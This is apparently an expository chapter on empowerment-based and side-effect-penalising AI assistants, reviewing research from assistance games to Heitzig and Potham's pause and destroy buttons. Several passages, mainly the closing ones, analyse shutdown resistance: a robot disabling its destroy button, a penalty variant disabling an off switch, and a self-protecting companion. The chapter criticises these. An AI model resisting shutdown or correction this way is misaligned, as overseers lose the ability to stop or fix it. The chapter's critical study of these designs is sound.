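A designer who doesn't count the machine's own options must still decide what it should do for other people. Several research groups have tried to build machines that help a person without first working out what that person wants. These machines aim to increase the number of choices open to the person.

### Why not infer the goal?

In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot share one reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot watches the person, estimates the reward from their behaviour and acts on the estimate. If somebody walks towards the kitchen with a full tray, the robot infers that they probably want to go in and opens the kitchen door.

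Heitzig and Potham object that this works only if the person has a true utility function and the robot can identify it. People's goals change, and the same behaviour often fits several goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) adds that people may act against their stated goals or not know their goals, and that an agent which optimises a slightly wrong reward can do harm.

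*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors, A to D, and a person who wants to go through C. A robot that infers goals may wrongly infer that the person wants B and open only that door. A robot designed to give the person more places to go needs to know what they can do, but not what they want. It opens both B and C, leaving A shut because the person does not fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

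The theory of power-seeking offers an argument for this approach. If most goals are easier to reach with more options, a helper who doesn't know a person's goal will probably help by adding options. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, support this argument with the theorem by Turner and colleagues, which also makes self-serving machines look dangerous. But the theorem is about most goals, counted equally, whereas a person has a few particular ones. A robot that doesn't know which options matter to a person will also spend time on ones that don't, so it will probably be slower than a robot that has guessed the goal correctly.

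### Asimov's laws as channel capacities

The first detailed proposal, Salge and Polani's *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), quotes von Foerster's imperative, in the wording that includes "total", as one of the precedents for empowerment. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani doubted that a robot could apply a word like "harm", which even lawyers disagree about, so they replaced each law with a channel capacity.

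For the law against harm, the robot keeps the person's empowerment high. For obedience, it maintains transfer empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what the robot later perceives. For self-protection, it maintains its own empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly soon becomes too slow as the number of actions and the time horizon grow. Shortcuts include sampling only some of the possible action sequences and treating the nearby world as a simple channel with Gaussian noise.

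In one simulation, a laser barrier stops a person but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam, because the person can then walk past. This holds only when the person is close enough to cross the barrier within the horizon; otherwise, the robot has no reason to block the laser. The person's empowerment falls if the robot stands right next to them and obstructs them. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it has a clear line of sight. This raises transfer empowerment, because people can use their movements as commands when the robot always reacts in the same way.

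These demonstrations use simulated people, and Salge and Polani acknowledge that the robot must recognise the person and have some model of what they can do and perceive. The choice of sensors in that model determines which abilities the robot protects, as the choice of states did for the visitor in the lift. How far ahead the robot looks matters just as much. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead might stop a bullet, but it would also treat an environmental law as purely harmful, because such a law restricts people now to prevent damage later.

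Salge and Polani also had to decide how to weigh the three quantities. They conjectured that human empowerment alone would suffice over a long enough horizon, because a person with a working and responsive robot can do more. In their example, a robot could scratch one person to prevent the destruction of every robot on Earth, since losing the robots would leave people less able to act for years. The conjecture is plausible, but it brings back the danger of a machine that protects itself as a means of serving people. In a dungeon game that Christian Guckelsberger and Salge had built, a companion character first escaped its own death, then rescued the player and finally defended itself. Salge and Polani suggest that accepting minor damage to keep a companion may be in the player's rational interest, but the player did not make that decision.

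### The spread of end states

Du and colleagues were the first to try the idea on real people. In their method, Assistance via Empowerment, the assistant maximises

*R* = *R*₀ + *c* × the person's empowerment,

where *R*₀ covers general aims such as avoiding collisions and *c* sets how much the person's empowerment counts. To estimate that empowerment quickly, the program runs a few random action sequences from the present state and computes the variance of the states in which they end.

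Variance is a rough substitute for the number of choices. Suppose one agent can end up only at 0 or 10 metres along a line, with equal probability, and another at any whole metre from 0 to 10, also with equal probability. The second agent has 11 possible end positions instead of two, but their variance is only 10, compared with 25 for the first. Random disturbances also raise the variance, although they reduce control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that using variance this way assumes equal noise everywhere.

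The first test used a simulated person on a grid, shut in by heavy blocks. An assistant could move the blocks but did not know which square the person wanted to reach. In one setup, four blocks surrounded a person in the centre. An assistant that inferred the goal from a list of two candidates always succeeded when the list included the true goal, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment, measured here by counting distinct end states, always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

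So the task took longer when the assistant didn't know the goal, but a wrong guess could prevent the person from finishing at all. Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal. Du and colleagues point out that if the assistant had switched to empowerment at that moment, it would have moved the block, and they propose combining the methods.

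In the test with real people, 20 participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the pilot has to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program shared the controls and could override the pilot. Each participant flew 50 rounds with a copilot trained with a bonus for increasing the spread of end positions and 50 with one trained without that bonus, in varying order. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it, a statistically clear difference.

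It is less clear whether more choice caused this result. Both copilots were also rewarded during training for landing at the right site, though they could not see where it was, so the method did not work from empowerment alone. The bonus mainly taught the copilot to steady the craft. Even a simulated pilot who never touched the controls landed in 9.7% of rounds with the bonus and 5.9% without, although that pilot had no influence for the copilot to increase. Participants rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of questions. When the designers made *c* too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Hovering preserved the pilot's options, since a landed craft can no longer go anywhere else, but it prevented the pilot from landing, which was the pilot's only aim.

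### Learning from another agent's behaviour

Du's method needs a simulator in which to try out random actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn by watching another agent, which they call the leader. They proposed that the helper maximise the leader's choice, added up over time with a discount, and gave three ways to measure it:

1. Discrete choice is the number of states in which the leader may be after *n* steps, given how it behaves.
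2. Entropic choice is the entropy of those states.
3. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, which is the cheapest to compute.

The first two measures are calculated with the helper's own actions held fixed. Otherwise the helper could raise its score by moving around, since its position is part of the state.

In Franzmeyer and colleagues' first test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper stood on the switch when it had a long horizon and put a high weight on the future. In the second test, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead end. A helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because a dead end offers few squares to move to. With a longer horizon, the helper moved out of the way. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du's method with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. The helper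 opened the door only with a horizon of 3, but with that horizon it also blocked the dead end, so none of the three worked in both tests.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice for two harder games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it, and a helper that maximised the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one rewarded for apples. In the other, three helpers shielded a leader from pursuers and did better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. They suspect this was because the helpers got more frequent feedback, since the leader's choice changes at every step and captures are rarer. The leaders were trained programs, and the helpers' reward came directly from the leader's policy. Nobody has such a policy for a human being.

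Immediate choice is also an odd thing to want for a person. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader picks better actions more often, so its next action is hard to predict when several actions are about equally good. That fits a fugitive with several escape routes. But the next action is just as hard to predict when all the actions are equally hopeless, and easy to predict when the leader knows where to go. A helper that consistently tried to increase this measure would therefore have a reason to keep people undecided.

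Myers and colleagues chose effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. They estimate it by contrastive training, in which a neural network learns to tell pairs of things that belong together from pairs that do not:

1. Record the situation, the assistant's action, the person's action and a situation some random number of steps later.
2. Train a network to give a high score when the later situation really followed from the recorded one and the two actions, and a low score when it comes from another recording.
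3. Train a second network in the same way, but without the person's action.
4. Reward the assistant with the first score minus the second.

Up to a constant, the difference estimates how much more likely the later situation becomes when you know what the person did. Suppose a lift has four reliable buttons, each leading to a different room and used equally often. Without knowing which button was pressed, you would give each room a probability of ¼. If you knew the button, you would give the room it leads to a probability of 1. The ratio is 4, so the assistant's reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the assistant rewired the lift so that every button led to the same room, its reward would be zero.

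They tested the method on Du's grid with up to ten blocks and in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. With two blocks, Du's method did as well as the new one and learned faster. With more blocks, it did worse than an assistant that acted at random, while the new method did much better. In the cramped kitchen of Overcooked, the new method scored 91, a method that inferred the person's reward scored 39, and Du's method scored 5. But a random assistant scored 69, so the new method's large lead over the other two mostly reflects how badly they did there. In the other two layouts, the new method beat the random assistant by 72 to 59 and by 8.4 to 6.0.

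One episode illustrates how this objective rewards following the person's lead over finishing the nearest task. The assistant ignored a nearly full pot and added an onion to a soup the simulated person had just started in an empty pot. Whether this was good help depends on whether the person cared more about having soup soon or about making that particular one.

Myers and colleagues also proved the first formal link between effective empowerment and reward. If *E* is effective empowerment, *J* the average reward that the person achieves and *β* a measure of how rationally they act, then

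√*E* ≤ (*β*/*e*) × *J*

for a long enough horizon. With *β* fixed, quadrupling *E* therefore doubles the least average reward the person can have. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. *J* is an average over those rewards, so the theorem guarantees nothing to a person with one particular aim. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who want a child. Parents have fewer options for holidays, and nobody wants an assistant that prevents births for that reason.

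The method was not tested on real people, and it requires the assistant to observe the person's actions. It also covers only one person at a time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how helping one person in this way can reduce a bystander's influence.

### An assistant that stops typing

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models. When a coding assistant suggests a long block of code, the programmer often accepts it and then has to repair the part where the assistant guessed wrong. To avoid this, the paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write only what is predictable and then hand over to the programmer.

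A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a piece of text a few characters long. Empower takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and asks a model how probable the following tokens are. It keeps the longest continuation for which

−log₂ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pᵢ*) < *η*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th token given everything before it and *η* is a threshold that the designer sets. This is the same as requiring the product to stay above 2^−*η*.

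Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and *η* is 1 bit, so their product has to stay above 0.5. The product is 0.9 after one token, 0.81 after two and 0.648 after three. The fourth would bring it down to about 0.13, so the continuation ends after three tokens. Ellis and colleagues fine-tune the assistant to produce those three tokens and stop. The assistant learns where to stop from many such examples, and does not apply the rule while it is helping someone.

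The method needs no user ratings and no tests of whether the code works. Ellis and colleagues trained on 4,138 problems from the competition site Codeforces, each with one attempted solution, and did not remove wrong solutions. A language model wrote the solutions, although the method is meant for text written by people. The model that estimated the probabilities received only the code, not the problem the code was meant to solve.

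Eighteen people then tried two assistants on one of two small Python exercises, simulating either a player on a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual shift keys. Each person worked alone for 25 minutes and then with each assistant for 15 minutes, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one trained with Empower and the other without that training but limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

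Participants preferred Empower 78% of the time (14 of 18 people; *p* = 0.015 on a one-sided test, while a two-sided test would give 0.031). They accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions, a rate 31% higher than the 6.18% for the other assistant. Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. Participants later deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower. 61% of participants said Empower made the more relevant suggestions, but that result could easily be chance.

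Ellis and colleagues also replaced the programmer with a larger language model, which accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to 10 tokens. They used 554 competition problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and counted a problem as solved if the program passed every test. The baselines were the untrained assistant, with and without a length limit, and assistants fine-tuned on the next 10 tokens, the next 20 tokens or a random number of tokens.

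| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Solved with Empower | Solved with the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% (trained on 20 tokens) |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% (trained on 10 tokens) |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% (trained on 10 tokens) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% (untrained, no limit) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% (untrained, 10 tokens) |
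| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% (untrained, 10 tokens) |

Empower came first in all six pairings, though the fifth was close to a tie, given standard errors of about two percentage points. It also came first on a score that gives less credit for a solved problem the more text the programmer had to read and write. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. In the detailed results, the gain over the 20-token version of that baseline is that large only where Llama-3.1-8B helped Llama-3.3-70B, from 9.7% to 28.2%. The average gain over that version across the six pairings is about 107%.

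### More choices, or fewer interruptions?

Ellis and colleagues conclude that a programmer who takes over at an unpredictable point has more choices about where the program goes. Their mathematics only partly supports this. A token's influence on the later program cannot exceed the uncertainty about that token, so a programmer who types something entirely predictable has no effective empowerment at that moment. An assistant can write such text without taking a decision away from anyone. But the inequality sets only an upper limit, so a very uncertain token can still make no difference to the later program.

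If a programmer is equally likely to call a counter *i*, *j*, *k* or *n*, her choice carries 2 bits of uncertainty. If she is equally likely to keep duplicate entries in a customer list or to delete them, that choice carries 1 bit. If one describes the future by the text of the program, as Ellis and colleagues do, her influence equals this uncertainty, because the text contains whatever she typed. The name then counts for twice as much as the duplicates. If one describes the future by what the program does, the name counts for nothing. Empower uses only probabilities, so it cannot distinguish choices that change what the program does from choices that don't.

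A predictable token can also matter a great deal. A comparison in code might use "less than" in 95 of 100 similar programs, but this programmer may need "less than or equal to". The assistant fills in the usual sign and continues. The rule can also make the assistant stop where there is nothing to decide. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product of the probabilities falls below 0.5 at the fourteenth token, so the assistant stops after thirteen routine ones.

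A further difficulty is that the assistant people preferred was much more willing to decide for them than the one that did well in the simulations, because the threshold was different. In the simulations *η* was 0.32, which keeps the product above 0.80. For the study with people, Ellis and colleagues chose *η* = 4 after a pilot, which lets the product fall to 0.0625. In the example with four tokens, training with *η* = 0.32 would teach the assistant to stop after two, while training with *η* = 4 would teach it to write all four, although the fourth had only a 20% chance.

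The study with people does establish that interruptions fell. Multiplying the number of suggestions by their average length gives about 9,000 characters per person with Empower and 27,000 with the other assistant, so participants had a third as much text to read with Empower. They accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so Empower's acceptance rate was higher because it made fewer bad suggestions, not because it made more useful ones. That is a real benefit, but an assistant that simply made suggestions less often might have provided it too, and the study did not include one. The study also does not report whether participants solved more of their exercise.

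The simulations are better evidence that the stopping point matters. When Gemma-3-27B worked with the untrained Llama assistant, limited to ten tokens, it accepted 65% of suggestions and solved 6.4% of the problems. With the Empower version, it accepted 67% and solved 17.6%. Neither short suggestions alone nor training on the same programs explains the difference, since the versions trained on a fixed number of tokens led to at most 7.0% of problems solved. But there is no result for the simulated programmer working alone, so Empower may have come first partly because it interfered least.

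The 14 to 4 preference in the coding exercise is evidence that people liked an assistant, not that it left them with more choices. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. A coding exercise carries fewer of these risks, but in the conversations studied, users gave higher ratings to those with more of this potential.

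A direct test would give programmers the same unfinished code and different goals. Suppose there are eight possible extensions, and a programmer finishes each within an hour with probability 0.5 when working alone and 0.7 with the assistant. Goal-attainment power, with *ζ* = 2 and no discount, would rise from log₂ (8 × 0.25) = 1 bit to log₂ (8 × 0.49) ≈ 1.97 bits. If the assistant helped only with the most common extension and slowed down the rest, power could fall even if most users were pleased. The simulations used many problems, but each had its own starting code and a single correct behaviour, so they do not show whether the assistant helps programmers reach more goals from the same code.

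*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) examines how empowerment relates to measures such as goal-attainment power. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) make decisions explicit in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*. Their coding agent, Aporia, asks the programmer about design decisions, records the answers in a list the programmer can edit, and writes the code from that list. Ellis and colleagues had earlier avoided asking questions because questions interrupt people. But a programmer who is asked about duplicate entries learns that there is something to decide, which she would have to notice herself if the assistant merely stopped typing.

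## Avoiding the irreversible loss of choices

A designer who finds it too hard to build a machine that widens people's choices may instead require it to do its job without destroying choices that people already have. Under this rule, a robot that carries boxes need not create new choices for anyone, but it should not break a vase in its path. Economists developed a theory of this weaker requirement in the 1970s, when they asked how much it is worth to keep a possibility open until more is known.

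### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974) found in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that the usual comparison of average costs and benefits makes irreversible developments look too attractive if planners will know more later. The French economist Claude Henry published on the same problem that year.

Suppose a town can build a dam that it could never remove. The dam will be worth either 100 or −60, with equal chance, so building now is worth 20 on average, and by the usual rule the town should build. But in a year the town's engineers will know which. If the town waits and builds only in the good case, it gains 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, a year later. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45, so the town should wait.

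Only part of the 45 comes from learning. A town that could postpone the dam but expected no news would build it next year for 0.9 × 20 = 18. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the difference between these two figures, that is, the value of postponing when one expects to learn minus the value of postponing when one does not:

quasi-option value = E[max(0, 0.9*X*)] − max(0, 0.9 E[*X*]) = 45 − 18 = 27,

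where *X* is what the dam turns out to be worth and E is the average. The two terms differ only in their order. A town that expects to learn picks the better course in each case and then averages, while a town that does not must average first and pick one course for both cases.

Traeger calls the other 18 the simple option value, the value of being able to build later at all. Building now is right only if its value exceeds the sum of the simple and quasi-option values, and here it is worth 20 while they sum to 45. Writers on investment use "option value" for a third quantity, the amount that the chance to wait adds to the value of the best now-or-never decision, which here is 45 − 20 = 25. Building now can be the better choice even when the quasi-option value is positive. If the bad outcome were −5 instead of −60, the quasi-option value would be 2.25, but building now would be worth 47.5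 and waiting only 45.

Waiting has quasi-option value only if the town expects to learn something that could change its decision. Suppose the engineers' report is right 60% of the time. The dam is then worth 36 on average after a favourable report and 4 after an unfavourable one, so the town would build either way and the quasi-option value is zero. If the report is right 70% of the time, the averages are 52 and −12, so the town would build only after a favourable report. Waiting is then worth 23.4, and the quasi-option value is 5.4. Waiting is better than building at once only if the report is right more than about 65% of the time.

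Few people have measured quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than conventional questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation they implicitly required for giving up a year to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup. Quasi-option value evidently varies a great deal between cases. The choice is also rarely all or nothing, and *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that some standard conclusions need modifying when a site can be partially developed.

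According to this theory, alternatives are worth keeping because people may later learn that one they would have discarded is better. Von Foerster's argument from responsibility does not give this reason, and it has little to do with the number of alternatives. If the town will never learn anything that could change which site it prefers, ten possible sites for the dam are worth no more than the best one.

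### Keeping humanity's options open

The town knows what it wants from a dam and is unsure only of the facts, but people can also be unsure what they will want in the future. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) values natural assets on the assumption that future preferences are uncertain, and finds that under certain conditions this uncertainty has the same effect as discounting future benefits less.

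Several philosophers extend the argument to uncertainty about what is good. Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that if we are deeply unsure of our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise value and steer the future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from permanent catastrophe and then take as long as it needs to work out which future is best, a period he called the long reflection. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), warned against locking in any one set of values, even one that seems good today. Like the dam, extinction and a permanent world tyranny are irreversible.

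Von Foerster would probably have liked the conclusion, but his premises don't support this argument for it. The argument's advocates expect later generations to know more about what is good. If the question of what is good is undecidable in his sense, later generations will decide the answer rather than find it. There may then be nothing to learn, and the quasi-option value would be zero. One could still leave the question open so that later people can decide it for themselves, which is close to Glanville's reason for remaining undecided. That argument is based on fairness rather than the value of information.

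The usual objection is that waiting closes options too. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and the warming that results from not spending it can't be undone. In the dam example, a landslide might destroy the site during the year of waiting, but waiting would still be the better choice unless the chance of this exceeded 56%. Slow learning weakens the case for waiting more. If the engineers needed nine years to find out, waiting would be worth 0.9⁹ × 50 ≈ 19, and the town should build at once.

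Advocates can reply that delay does little harm on the time scale they have in mind. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. This answers the complaint about lost time but leaves two problems. Someone must make everyone wait, including people who are already sure of their values and able to impose them, and an authority strong enough to do this could become permanent. The calculation also assumes that whoever decides later will decide well. A council that learns the truth about the dam but decides wrongly 40% of the time gains no more by waiting than one that follows a report that is wrong 40% of the time. The argument is therefore convincing against steps that would end all further deliberation, but much less convincing as a general reason for delay.

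### Penalties for closing off the future

A robot rewarded only for delivering a box has no incentive to avoid breaking a vase in its way. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but could never list everything the robot should leave alone. Several researchers have instead tried to use one general penalty for closing off possibilities.

In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step its reward for the task minus *β* × *d*, where *β* is a weight that the designer sets and

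*d* = the average over all states *s* of max(0, *R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*)).

*R*(*x*, *s*) is γⁿ if the agent needs *n* steps to get from *x* to *s*, and 0 if it can never get there. The designer compares the present situation with a baseline, such as the situation that would exist if the robot had done nothing. Suppose a room has 100 possible states, all reachable from the baseline, and the vase is intact in 40 of them. If the robot breaks the vase and γ = 1, it can no longer reach those 40 states, so *d* is 0.4.

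A simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues compared this penalty with relative reachability in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Neither push can be completely undone, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The agent pushed the box into the corner under the simpler penalty, but pushed it to the right under relative reachability, because this leaves more states within reach.

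Alexander Turner, who later led the work on power-seeking, replaced states with goals. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the designer gives the agent a set of extra reward functions besides the real one. *Qᵢ*(*a*) is the most that the agent could still collect of extra reward *i* after action *a*. The agent then maximises

reward − *λ* × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*a*) − *Qᵢ*(nothing)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(nothing).

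Suppose there are three extra rewards, and the agent could collect 10, 8 and 12 of them if it did nothing now, or 10, 5 and 14 if it pushed a crate. The changes add up to 5 and the total for doing nothing is 30, so with *λ* = 0.67 the penalty for pushing the crate is 0.67 × 5/30, or about 0.11. The method, attainable utility preservation, counts the gain of 2 as well as the loss of 3. Counting gains matters when people are about to switch the agent off. Disabling the switch would increase its ability to collect every extra reward compared with doing nothing, so only a penalty on gains discourages it.

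Turner and colleagues tried the method in five grid worlds. The full version did as well as possible in each. It kept a crate out of a corner, avoided bumping into a person, left its off switch alone, did not undo a rescue, and let a pallet pass on its way to somebody. An agent without any penalty managed only the last two. A version that penalised losses but not gains disabled the switch. The extra rewards were random and unrelated to crates or people, and five were enough in the crate world. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that even a single random reward could prevent many side effects in larger environments. The same kinds of damage probably hinder most goals, so an agent that protects a few arbitrary goals protects others too.

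Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) propose the future-tasks method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They reason that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent therefore earns a bonus for being able to complete an unknown next task, which is to reach some state of the world, with every state equally likely. For each possible task, the method compares two hypothetical agents, one starting from the present state and one from the baseline. If they need *n* and *n*′ steps to complete the task, the bonus is γ to the power of the larger number. An agent reduces its bonus by making a task harder than it would have been, but gains nothing by making it easier.

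The method gave good but not perfect results in four kinds of grid world, with one approximation of it for larger problems. An agent that collected three coins among three boxes caused three side effects per round without the bonus and about one with it. These worlds are tiny, and their designers built each one to expose a particular fault. They show which incentives a penalty creates, but not whether anyone could compute the penalty for a real setting such as a kitchen.

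### Undoing one's own work

The results depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a conveyor belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and a robot earns a reward for lifting it off. With an inaction baseline, the robot is penalized for every difference from what would have happened if it had done nothing. The vase would have broken, so the penalty continues as long as the vase is whole. To avoid this penalty, the robot puts the vase back on the belt once it has collected its reward. In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with an inaction baseline did this under most versions of the penalty.

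One could instead compare the present with the starting state. The robot then leaves the rescued vase alone, but it interferes with other people. If the belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, the robot takes the sushi off before the customer can reach it, because eating it is irreversible.

Turner and colleagues chose a third baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalized once, when it lifts the vase, and has no reason to put it back. To catch delayed damage, the method also simulates what would happen if the robot did nothing from then on. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this baseline in their work on relative reachability, but by 2020 they had found a case where it fails. In their example, a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for this when it opens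 the door. After that, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues went back to comparing with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start.

| The robot compares the present with | Sushi on its way to a customer | A vase that it has rescued | A door that it has opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| the starting state | takes the sushi away | leaves the vase safe | closes the door |
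| what would exist if it had never acted | leaves the sushi alone | puts the vase back to break | closes the door |
| what would exist if it had skipped its last action | leaves the sushi alone | leaves the vase safe | leaves the door open |

Closing the door and returning the vase to the belt both undo something the robot did. The first is sensible and the second absurd only because of the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest building that purpose into the reward, for example by rewarding the robot for every moment the vase is whole rather than for lifting it. This works, but the designer then has to specify the purpose, because the general penalty doesn't include it.

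"Doing nothing" can also be hard to define. For a robot driving on a winding road, it means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car counts as no harm by comparison. When chance is involved, the right comparison may be unknowable. If a visitor would have knocked over a vase one time in ten, the robot should accept a broken vase in those cases and avoid breaking it in the others, but outside a simulation nobody can tell which case has occurred.

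The imperative has the same difficulty, because an "increase" also has to be measured against something. A city might plan to close a library that opens six days a week, and a machine might keep it open for three. People would then have fewer choices than the year before, but more than if the library had closed. None of von Foerster's wordings makes clear which comparison he meant.

Later work adapts these methods. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses a substitute assistant, such as one that acts at random, as the baseline and measures what a person's own actions can bring about. Reachability can miss a loss of this kind. If an assistant decides when every door opens, a person may still get into all the rooms, but no longer through their own actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty to language-model agents by replacing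 the extra rewards with scores from several overseers.

Heitzig and Potham raise a more basic objection, that reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent can still do rather than what people can. A robot on wheels, for example, loses no options when it blocks a staircase, but people do. Their own objective is based on people's power to attain their goals. It has no separate penalty for irreversible acts, but they try to show that an agent pursuing it would still be cautious.

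### Asking twice before obeying

Heitzig and Potham consider a person who wants a robot to do either A or B and who gives the wrong order with probability *ε*. The robot commits itself in advance to act only after *k* matching orders in a row. If the orders don't match, the person starts again. Each order takes time, which the person discounts by γ. The chance that the robot eventually does what the person wanted, reduced for delay, is

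*C* = γᵏ*p* / (1 − γᵏ*q*),

where *p* = (1 − *ε*)ᵏ is the probability that all *k* orders are right and *q* = 1 − *p* − *ε*ᵏ is the probability that they disagree.

With *ε* = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, *C* is 0.891 for one order, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three. The robot therefore most likely asks for two orders in all, the original and one confirmation. A third would prevent a few more mistakes but would take too much time. If the person is wrong only 1% of the time, the robot obeys at once, and at 30% it asks for three orders. At 49% it again obeys at once, because the orders are so close to random that more of them would add too little information to justify the delay. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would never ask for confirmation, because a mistaken order determines what happens just as well as a correct one.

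This is how one would want a careful assistant to behave, but the formula does not depend on what A and B are. The robot asks for as many confirmations before making tea instead of coffee as before demolishing one house instead of another. Heitzig and Potham also argue that delaying an irreversible act leaves the decision with the person for longer. That is plausible, but the proof does not use it, because the robot's objective there counts only the person's power when the orders begin.

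### Permitting a pause, resisting destruction

Heitzig and Potham's other result concerns a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one to pause it and one to destroy it. Each enabled button gives the person one more bit of power. The person loses the power that the robot's help provides, temporarily if the robot is paused and permanently if it is destroyed. They find that for most settings the robot disables the destroy button, but keeps the pause button enabled unless the person would use it too often or depends on the robot too much.

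In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 per step. The robot permits pausing if it expects to be paused less than about one-eleventh of the time. By their approximation, if it expects to be paused 5% of the time, it permits the destroy button only if the chance of the person pressing it is below about 0.1% per step.

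The proof appears to make the robot more tolerant of being paused than the paper's own objective would. Under the paper's definition of long-term power, with the parameters for aversion to inequality set to 1, the penalty for a moment of low power doubles with every bit the person loses, so losing ten bits makes it about a thousand times larger. The proof instead raises the number of bits to a negative power, so a fall from 100 to 90 hardly matters. Under the definition, the robot in the example would permit pausing only if it expected to be paused less than about 0.1% of the time. If its help were worth two bits instead of ten, the limit would be about a third of the time, and if it were worth one bit there would be no limit. The claim that the robot usually allows a pause therefore holds for a robot that people could easily do without, but the robot becomes less willing to be paused as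 people rely on it more.

The robot's resistance to being destroyed is troubling even if one accepts the proof. The robot disables the button that would destroy it because its model predicts that people would be worse off without the robot. But people are most likely to want to destroy a robot when they think its model is wrong, which is when its prediction is least reliable. The pause button doesn't make up for this, because the same robot decides whether that button works.

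The robot also learns nothing from the person's wish to destroy it, because the model treats a button press as an event with a fixed probability, like a power cut. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a robot that is unsure what a person wants and so treats their decision to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something bad. Such a robot can have good reason to leave the switch alone. This is another case of quasi-option value, because letting the person decide is worth something to the robot only if it expects their decision to be better informed than its own. Heitzig and Potham's robot has no such reason because it is designed to form no beliefs about what people want.

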